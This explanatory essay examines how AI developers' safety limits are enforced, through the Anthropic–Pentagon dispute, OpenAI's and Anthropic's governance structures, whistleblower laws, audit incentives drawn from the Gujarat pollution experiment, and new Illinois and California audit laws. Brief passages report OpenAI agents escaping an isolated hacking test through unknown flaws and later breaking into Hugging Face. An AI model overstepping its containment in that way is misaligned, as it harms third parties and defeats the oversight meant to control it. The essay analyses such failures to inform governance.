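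Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said that it didn't intend to do either of the forbidden things, that existing law and policy already covered both, and that a private supplier shouldn't be able to veto military decisions. The Pentagon's position has a serious argument behind it. Voters can remove a government but not a software company, and a commander can't easily plan operations with a tool whose maker might object partway through.

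Anthropic replied that current models weren't reliable enough to safely control weapons on their own. Its objection to surveillance was partly about the law. Government agencies can buy data about people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine this data into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Allowing "all lawful purposes" would therefore permit uses that lawmakers had never considered. The company supported other military uses and offered to work with the Pentagon on making autonomous weapons more reliable.

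Defense secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree, and it refused. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. The label threatened Anthropic's sales well beyond the contract, because defence contractors would have to stop using Claude in their military work.

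Anthropic sued. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco suspended the president's order and the designation while the case continued. She found that the government had probably punished the company for publicly criticising its position, which would violate the First Amendment. She observed that the Pentagon could simply stop using Claude if it was worried about its chain of command. But the Pentagon had also relied on a second law, which Anthropic had to challenge in a different court. On 8 April, the appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under that law while it considered the case.

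Judge Lin's order limited how a government may retaliate against a developer that says no. It didn't rule on whether Anthropic's restrictions were wise or require the Pentagon to accept them, and the government remained free to buy elsewhere. Within hours of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified use. It said the deal contained similar protections, although it had accepted the wording about lawful purposes that Anthropic had refused. A developer can keep its own product out of a use it considers unsafe, but it can't stop the customer from using a willing rival's product instead.

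## Can ownership, boards and protected dissent hold a company to its limits?

A developer that refuses a customer or holds back a model gives up money that its owners might want. Whether it can keep doing so depends on who can overrule the people who say no, and on what happens to those people afterwards. OpenAI and Anthropic both have unusual legal structures meant to protect such decisions. Each now runs its business as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the shareholders' profit.

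### The week OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

OpenAI's earlier structure gave its board strong formal power over the company. A nonprofit controlled the business, most of its directors held no shares, and the board could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's approval. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board.

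Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. They had several reasons. The board had barely explained why it dismissed Altman, many employees trusted him, and a planned share sale at a valuation of $86 billion would have made some of them rich. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

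OpenAI's directors had the legal power to remove Altman and owned no shares that could lose value if they did. But most of the company's value lay in its staff, who could leave for Microsoft, which was willing to hire them. The staff and Microsoft could therefore effectively veto the directors' decision, even though no charter gave them that power.

Altman's dismissal doesn't show what happens when a board tries to stop a release. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI summarized the findings, saying that a breakdown of trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the board a safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4, and that director Helen Toner found it had approved only one. If that is right, safety was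 part of the dispute, because a board can't enforce a limit if it can't rely on what managers say about safety checks.

### What OpenAI promised two attorneys general

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the business and the power to appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to oppose the change in return for several undertakings:

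- The Foundation's safety and security committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and must disregard the shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair sits on the Foundation's board but not on the board of the business, whose meetings he may observe. The chair at the time was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.
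- Within a year, at least two of the Foundation's directors, including the chair, had to be people who didn't also sit on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

The committee can stop a model directly, which no outside body at Anthropic can do. But the Foundation's board chooses the committee's members, and when the new structure began, Altman and every other Foundation director except Kolter were also directors of the business. If the committee stopped an important launch, it would therefore answer to people who were also responsible for the company's success. The attorneys general are not part of this group, and OpenAI can't dismiss them. But they would have to learn of a problem before they could act, and they don't have laboratories to test a model.

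The Foundation also has money at stake. When the company was valued at $500 billion, the Foundation's shares were worth about $130 billion, so a 5% fall after a cancelled launch would have cost it $6.5 billion it could have spent on charity. Its directors wouldn't lose that money personally, but the potential loss to charity gives them a respectable reason to favour the launch.

OpenAI was still raising private capital in the autumn of 2026, so it had not yet had to explain this arrangement to stock-market investors in a prospectus. The closest test of the arrangement is the company's decision that autumn to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems gave the public explanation, which is evidence that OpenAI's managers will sometimes cancel a launch. It doesn't show whether the committee would overrule managers who wanted to go ahead.

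### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in fields such as AI safety and national security. The trust holds Class T shares, which pay nothing but let it elect and remove a majority of the board.

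The trustees can't stop a release themselves. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they can't dismiss the chief executive either. If chief executive Dario Amodei wanted to release a model that the trustees thought unsafe, they would have to persuade their directors to intervene, or replace them with directors who would. That could work against a policy the trustees had disliked for months, but it is a slow way to stop a launch planned for the following week.

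The trustees would at least hear about some decisions in time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that before the listing, Anthropic had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The right to elect a majority is also worth little if the trustees don't use it. ailabwatch noted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that they were due to choose their first director in the autumn of 2023, but that Anthropic announced the appointment, of Jay Kreps, only in May 2024. Kreps resigned in May 2026, a month after the trust had appointed its newest director, and loops found that his seat was still empty in early October. The board then had three directors chosen by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Because the chief executive had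 the deciding vote in a tie, the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the managers they were meant to supervise for at least several months before the listing.

| Who | Can they stop a release? | Who can remove them? | What do they lose by saying stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes, directly | The Foundation's board | Possibly their seats, while the Foundation's shares may fall |
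| Anthropic's trustees | Only through the directors they elect | The other trustees, who choose members for one-year terms | Possibly their seats, but they hold no stake in the company |
| The trust's directors at Anthropic | Yes, if they form a majority of the board | The trust | Possibly their seats |
| Anthropic's founders, as managers | Yes | The board, as far as their jobs are concerned | Part of a very large fortune |

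Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists between 241 and 245 million shares for each of the seven founders, including some options. At the offer price of $83, Dario Amodei's shares were worth about $20 billion, and a delay that lowered the price by 5% would cost him $1 billion. He has written that the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which would reduce his own loss to about $200 million, still far more than the manager with a $100,000 bonus had to lose.

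### What Anthropic told its shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, counts five classes of stock, only one of which the public can buy. The founders jointly hold one Class F share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that this voting power was meant to help insulate the founders from outside shareholders.

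Anthropic tells investors in its prospectus that its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. According to NDTV Profit, the company warns that this could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if its shares suffer. *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* (Jarvis, 2026) reports that the company also warns that shareholders may find it difficult to replace directors and managers.

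An investor who buys the shares despite these warnings will find it hard to complain later that the company put safety first, but the warnings don't oblige Anthropic to put it first. The duty to "balance" is weaker than the one OpenAI accepted for safety questions, which requires its directors to disregard profit. Under Delaware law, a director of a public benefit corporation meets the duty to balance by making an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve. Most decisions to launch a product meet this standard, as do most decisions to delay one.

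Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, and in a listed company they need to hold at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At $83 a share, $2 million is about 24,000 shares. Someone harmed by a model can't sue over this duty unless they hold enough shares. Anthropic says it "cannot assure" investors that it will achieve its purpose (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, 2026).

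Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* found two conflicting messages in the filing. Anthropic presents itself as a company with a mission, but it also describes using AI to speed up AI development as central to its plans, and claims it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Zvi thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is unlikely to give a company's full opinion on either, since lawyers write it to sell shares and prevent lawsuits.

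On the day of Anthropic's listing, Dario Amodei promised that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to train and release its models and would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

The founders' votes protect them from shareholders who want faster growth, but the company still has to pay its bills. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or about $68 billion annualized. It also had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could survive a pause of several months. In a much longer pause,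 it would still owe money for computers it had planned to fund with sales of new models.

### Who can overrule the trust?

Anthropic set up the trust so that a supermajority of stockholders could change its powers without the trustees' consent. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes this as a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees' actions.

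An override is useful because the trustees choose their own successors and answer to nobody. Without one, incompetent or corrupt people who gained control of the trust would keep it permanently. But a supermajority might also override trustees who were doing their job. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raised this danger, and ailabwatch argued that nobody could assess it without knowing how large the supermajority had to be and who held the votes. In October 2026, loops was still asking Anthropic to publish the trust agreement.

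After reading the prospectus, Zvi concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on certain special matters through another class of share, and Zvi says their votes are almost entirely proportional to the stock they have pledged to charity. Outside investors therefore can't remove the trust just by buying enough shares. But the founders include the chief executive and the president, whom the trust's directors are supposed to supervise. If those directors dismissed Dario Amodei over a release, he and his co-founders could strip the trust of its power with the employees' support.

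OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, although they had no formal vote. Anthropic's employees might behave differently, since many joined because of its concern for safety and the voters are the ones who gave most to charity. But they also own shares. The Tech Portal reports that employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, while most other holdings were locked up for up to 180 days. A conflict that halved the share price during those months would be expensive for nearly everyone entitled to vote on it.

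The founders won't hold this power forever. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters article, explains that once most of them have left and the Class F share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups serving three-year terms, so that an outsider can't replace all the directors in one year. The trust will matter more by then, and Zvi expects it to run the company. But Zvi describes the trustees as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, so they might not recognise an unsafe release.

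Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust is publicly known to have stopped a release that managers wanted. Anthropic withheld Mythos and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1, but the managers seem to have agreed with both decisions. The committee and the trust may have influenced such decisions in private, and their existence may have made managers more careful. OpenAI's board lost the only open conflict so far, in 2023.

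### Safety staff with the power to stop work

Boards meet a few times a year, while people lower in the company make most of the decisions that weaken a limit. Barkett and colleagues point out that in all three of their historical cases, people raised concerns through the proper channels, and managers followed procedure in overruling them. They recommend that a company document each safety objection, answer it in writing, and send it upwards by a route that bypasses the managers responsible for the schedule.

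The US Navy has gone further. In April 1963, the submarine USS Thresher sank during a test dive with 129 people on board. The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that covers the parts of a submarine that keep water out and help it surface after flooding. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, describes in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) how it divides authority among three groups:

1. The programme manager controls the budget and schedule, and chooses among designs that meet the requirements.
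2. An independent technical authority sets the requirements and decides which designs are acceptable.
3. A safety and quality organisation checks that the work complies.

A manager who is behind schedule can't waive a requirement on their own. The programme requires objective evidence, such as an inspection record or a test result, so an engineer's confidence in a weld isn't enough. If the evidence is missing, the submarine doesn't get its certificate.

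Between 1915 and 1963, the Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes. It has lost one since, USS Scorpion in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. Better materials and more experience must account for some of the improvement, but the record impressed the board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for much of their funding, so the board recommended a separately funded technical authority that would control the requirements and every waiver, and have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

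AI developers have only parts of this. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations, management decides, and the Foundation's committee can reverse the decision. Anthropic's 2024 policy left the decision to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". The company gave the officer's job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. He understands the models and could certainly make himself heard. But the Navy wouldn't let a shipyard's co-owner sign the certificate, and Kaplan helps run the research that the policy is meant to limit and had shares worth about $20 billion at the offer price.

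An independent authority at an AI company would have weaker evidence than its submarine counterpart. Engineers know how much pressure a hull must bear and can test a pipe against that figure. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a model's tendency to deceive, so the AI authority would often have to rely on judgement, which managers can dispute more easily than a failed pressure test. SUBSAFE also works partly because it is narrow and leaves out most of the submarine. An authority that could stop any AI project for any reason would soon make enemies or stop using its power.

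The Navy also has no competitor that will sell the submarine first. It pays for the delay and would bear the loss of the ship and crew, so it benefits from its own caution. An AI developer also pays for the delay, but much of the benefit goes to outsiders. A company could still copy the division of authority for a few clear requirements. For example, a technical authority could own the rule that a hacking test must have no route to the internet, and the team running the test would need the authority's written consent to continue after a breach. Under that rule, OpenAI's on-call staff could not have decided on their own to let the test continue on 27 June 2026.

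### When leaving could cost an employee's shares

An employee whom managers overrule can resign and warn the public, but until 2024 OpenAI made that very expensive. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that May that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company. The agreement also barred them from mentioning it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said his equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

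Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the clause, but Vox then published company documents that contained it and had his signature. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity. It removed the clause and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares. The threat had probably worked without OpenAI ever carrying it out, since people who signed stayed quiet and outsiders couldn't know what they would otherwise have said.

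The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn about risks. They noted that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the dangers they worried about weren't yet illegal.

### Which warnings the law protects

California responded with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that has applied since January 2026. The European Union extended its Whistleblower Directive to breaches of the AI Act from August 2026. Its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. In the US Congress, senators led by Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The table describes the federal bill as introduced.

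| | Whom it covers | Which warnings | Reported to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer or the authorities, and in some circumstances the public |
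| Federal bill | Employees and contractors | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or a security flaw that could let someone steal AI technology | Federal agencies, Congress, or a superior |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that flatters people into a crisis one at a time wouldn't qualify, and even if it did, the law wouldn't protect a product engineer who noticed it. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law, but it has the gap described in the open letter, because it doesn't cover reports of dangers that are legal.

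The second ground in SB 53, reporting a violation of the law itself, may prove more useful. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids materially misleading statements about them. A covered employee is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke its framework or misdescribed a shortened test. But the company does not break the law if it rewrites the framework and publishes its reasons. To be protected, an employee who thinks the new version is reckless has to show reasonable grounds for believing that it creates a catastrophic danger.

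Anthropic's listing also brought its employees under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic rushed a model while assuring investors that it was taking all the time it needed, an employee could report the contradiction to the Securities and Exchange Commission. But courts often treat such broad assurances as mere optimism, so a false statement about a particular test would make a much stronger case.

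These laws all forbid retaliation, but none requires a company to do what the employee asks. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly emailed executives about poor monitoring were heard, and the published accounts don't claim that anyone punished them. If they wrote after January 2026, worked in safety and reasonably feared a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines, the law would have protected their jobs, but the executives could still have told them that the tests had to go ahead.

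An employee in that position needs to reach somebody else with the power to stop the work. SB 53 helps a little by requiring large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report the disclosures to officers and directors every quarter. At OpenAI, such a report could reach people who sit on the committee that can halt a release. But a quarterly report could come too late. In 2026, only two weeks passed between the alert of 27 June and the start of the break-in at Hugging Face.

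## Do outside audits work when the audited company pays?

An outside auditor can discover that a company shortened a test even if no employee reports it. But the company usually chooses the auditor, pays it and decides whether to rehire it, so a lenient auditor is more likely to keep the client.

Suppose an auditing firm makes $1 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five more years. An honest but harsh report would raise the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, an expected loss of $1.5 million. A false report has a 2% chance of being discovered, which would lose the firm its $20 million licence, so the expected loss is only $400,000. The firm is therefore better off financially if it lies. That would change if a regulator rechecked a fifth of all reports and caught every false one among them, because the expected loss from lying would rise to at least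 $4 million. It would also change if the regulator assigned the auditor, because a harsh report would no longer put the contract at risk.

### The experiment in Gujarat

The best direct test of these remedies comes from polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator, which had required these factories to hire a certified auditor since 1996. The auditor visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the factory and the regulator.

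Under the rules, auditors who cheated could lose their certificates, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

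- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central pool of money raised for the study paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a recheck but got no warning of one.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

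Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system, which allowed a comparison across all pollutants:

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| According to the rechecks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old system, auditors tended to invent numbers that just met the standard. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the rechecks. Under the new system, 39% of auditors' readings were still in that range, compared with 14% of the rechecks, so some false reporting continued.

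Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new one. The new system is therefore unlikely to have simply attracted more honest auditors.

When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the fall in air pollution was smaller and not statistically significant. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Duflo and colleagues point out that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so the owners of those plants had the most to fear from an honest report.

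The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14, although other samples from the same plants suggest those readings were genuine.

The experiment can't show which part of the new system mattered most, because the plants got the parts as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy-based pay began, which suggests that the pay helped. But the pay began at once for all the plants under the new system, so something else that changed then could have contributed.

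### What carries over to AI

The result most likely to carry over to AI is that the same auditors behave differently when the client can't choose or dismiss them. It concerns how audit firms respond to the risk of losing business, which has little to do with pollution. Duflo and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

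Rechecking is harder to transfer to AI because many AI risks have no agreed measurement. Gujarat's law limited particles to 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment. But if one AI evaluator finds that a model can do 10% of the steps needed to make a dangerous virus and another finds 30%, the first may have been lenient, or the second may have been better at drawing out the model's abilities. A regulator can't fairly cut the first evaluator's pay without knowing which.

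Some facts about AI safety are easier to recheck. A second auditor can look up whether a developer ran every test its safety framework promised, how many days the testers had, and whether they finished before the release. An engineer can also try to reach the internet from a supposedly isolated network. Such a test might not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about.

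Random assignment also requires enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. Far fewer organisations can competently test a frontier model, and they have few potential clients. An auditor with five clients of similar size loses a fifth of its income if one leaves, so an honest report puts a larger share of its income at risk than it did for a firm that audited dozens of factories.

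An honest report must also have consequences. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. If nothing happens to an AI developer after a bad audit, better auditors will produce better information but may not make the developer more careful.

### Boeing's own certifiers

A regulator can also delegate its checks to the manufacturer's staff, as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA must certify new aircraft, but it lets some Boeing employees act as its representatives. Barkett and colleagues, drawing on the congressional investigation, write that these employees did much of the safety analysis and certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw. When the FAA's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them.

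The House transportation committee's final report in 2020 describes a 2012 simulator test of the software that later pushed down the noses of two airliners. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and he judged the result catastrophic. Several of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

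The FAA had reasons to delegate. It doesn't have enough engineers to check every part of an aircraft, and the people who design a system usually know it best. It had also delegated work for decades while flying became much safer. After the crashes, Congress kept the practice but required the FAA to approve individual representatives, and made it an offence for their managers to interfere with them.

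Barkett and colleagues see the same arrangement in AI, where developers define, run and enforce most of the tests that are supposed to restrain them. The companies that make frontier models also accumulate the knowledge needed to test them. But Boeing needed the FAA's approval to sell its aircraft, whereas no American agency has to approve a frontier model before release. Barkett and colleagues recommend outside evaluators who don't depend on the developer for money or access and can publish their findings.

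### Evaluators who come by invitation

Today's external evaluators fall short of this, mainly because they need the developer's permission. METR doesn't charge for its evaluations, but a company that dislikes its findings can still give it less time or stop inviting it. The company can also limit what METR examines, as in the Hugging Face investigation, which left out OpenAI's safeguards.

A developer may also control what an evaluator publishes. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to review and approve the text, and METR said this wasn't true of its other reports. Readers can't rule out that OpenAI removed something important, though the approval requirement doesn't show that it did.

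Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute, so it has more protection from commercial pressure. But developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't stop a release. A developer that gets a bad result from METR or the institute decides for itself what to do next.

Outside evaluators also often start late. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, note that safety checks are largely left to developers or to evaluators they hire to test the final product. By the time those evaluators test a model, the company may have been using it internally for months.

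Outside evaluators embedded in a company could notice problems earlier, such as a test that the company had cut short. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting such evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. It isn't clear whether either company has them in place yet, who would choose and pay them, or what they could publish without permission.

Embedded evaluators may come to see things as their hosts do. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Better incentives largely overcame this in Gujarat, but those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. An embedded evaluator would see the same researchers every working day and might hope to be hired by them.

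The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at operating nuclear plants in the United States and limits how long they can stay at one site. It recovers most of its costs through fees on the companies it regulates, so the plants help to pay for their inspectors. But a plant can't choose its inspector, negotiate a lower fee for a friendlier one, or end the inspector's employment. An AI developer could likewise pay for its evaluators without controlling them.

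### The laws in Illinois and California

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on 6 July 2026 requiring independent audits of frontier AI developers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to do so. Illinois based it on laws in California and New York. Industry lobbyists had urged lawmakers to create a "de facto" national standard, according to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*.

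| | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Who sees the result? | What follows a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The plant and the regulator | A possible fine or closure |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central pool | The plant and the regulator | A possible fine or closure |
| METR at OpenAI, 2026 | OpenAI, by invitation | No fee, but free computing credits | The public | OpenAI decides |
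| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The state and the public, with redactions | The attorney general may sue over a breach |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Usually the developer | The law doesn't require publication | Nothing automatic |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings.

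These conditions rule out a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor can still lose next year's contract by writing a harsh one. The law does not provide for assigned auditors or rechecks. It also does not limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, so on this point it is weaker than Gujarat's old system.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and reports. The audit mainly checks whether the developer follows its own framework, and the law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether that framework is strict enough. As under California's SB 53, a developer can legally weaken its framework if it publishes a justification, so it can still pass the audit after doing so.

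The developer receives the report first. Within 30 days, it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The law gives officials no clear right to read the unredacted report. They can ask for access, but the developer may redact that version too. Lawmakers evidently thought officials might obtain some unredacted reports, because another part of the law exempts those held by the state from public-records requests.

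A developer can still release a model after a bad audit, but the audit can give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its framework or made misleading statements about it. A court can then impose a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. At its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Such a company might worry more about publication of the audit report, if customers or investors read it.

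Illinois could remove part of the conflict of interest by paying auditors from a central pool and assigning them to developers itself. The law already requires each large developer to pay a share of the state's administrative costs, and lawmakers could fund the pool with similar fees.

California's SB 813 became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; text reprinted in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). By January 2028, a state agency must set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

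The agency's procedures for withdrawing a designation must consider misrepresentations and conflicts of interest. Designated auditors must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes in their funding, though the law doesn't require them to publish their findings on any company. Gujarat could also revoke dishonest auditors' certificates, but this did little good while nobody was rechecking their work.

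Developers may want an audit because it could help them in court. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant, though not conclusive. This gives careful developers a reason to prove their care, but it also gives careless ones a reason to look for a lenient auditor, which makes strict audit criteria more important.

Another California bill, AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state and that the public be able to report their misconduct. This register would help people check whether an auditor had a bad record, but it wouldn't by itself change who hires the auditor.

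### Should regulators pay for every fault found?

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) show in *Both Eyes Open* how paying auditors for each fault they find could backfire, even though it is an obvious remedy if auditors gain by overlooking faults. They model a "regulatory market", in which the government sets safety targets and AI companies must use a licensed private regulator to show that they meet those targets. The model builds on Han and colleagues' earlier analysis of a race between safe and unsafe developers.

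Each regulator in the model can be diligent or idle. Diligence lowers a regulator's payoff by 1 and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while an idle regulator catches nobody. Companies can see whether their regulator is diligent before they decide how to behave, and some are careful only when they might get caught.

When regulators earn a bounty of 1.2 for catching unsafe companies, a diligent regulator deters these companies from unsafe behaviour. It then has nobody to catch and loses 1, whereas an idle regulator loses nothing. Regulators learn to be idle, and the companies go back to being unsafe. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend paying regulators unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Under these "vigilant incentives", a diligent regulator that keeps companies safe earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, while an idle one earns nothing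 because it misses the unsafe behaviour.

Gujarat's accuracy-based pay had a similar advantage, because an auditor could earn the top rate by correctly reporting that a plant was clean.

The scheme has limits even within the model. If companies were reckless no matter how diligent the regulator was, a payment of 1.2 would leave the regulator with an average loss of about 0.57, because it would keep the payment only if it caught both racing companies, which happens 36% of the time. A larger payment would solve this, but it would also encourage regulators to slow companies down when speed is more valuable than caution in the model.

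The main difficulty in practice is that the government must discover what the regulator missed. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government must therefore be able to monitor AI companies itself. If a missed fault shows up only in a rare catastrophe, the government might discover it too late to withdraw anyone's payment. Incident reports, whistleblowers and government rechecks could reveal some failures earlier.

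### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to limit what auditors see. Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the developer's safeguards, and each auditor with access to the weights is another target for spies. A detailed report on a model's weaknesses could also help people exploit them. An auditor with several clients depends less on any one of them, but might carry trade secrets from one developer to another.

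Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the company's premises and restrict how auditors take notes and copy or remove documents. Auditors must still get all the materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes under the law. This seems a sensible compromise for the most sensitive material, since an auditor can inspect a server without removing a copy of the model.

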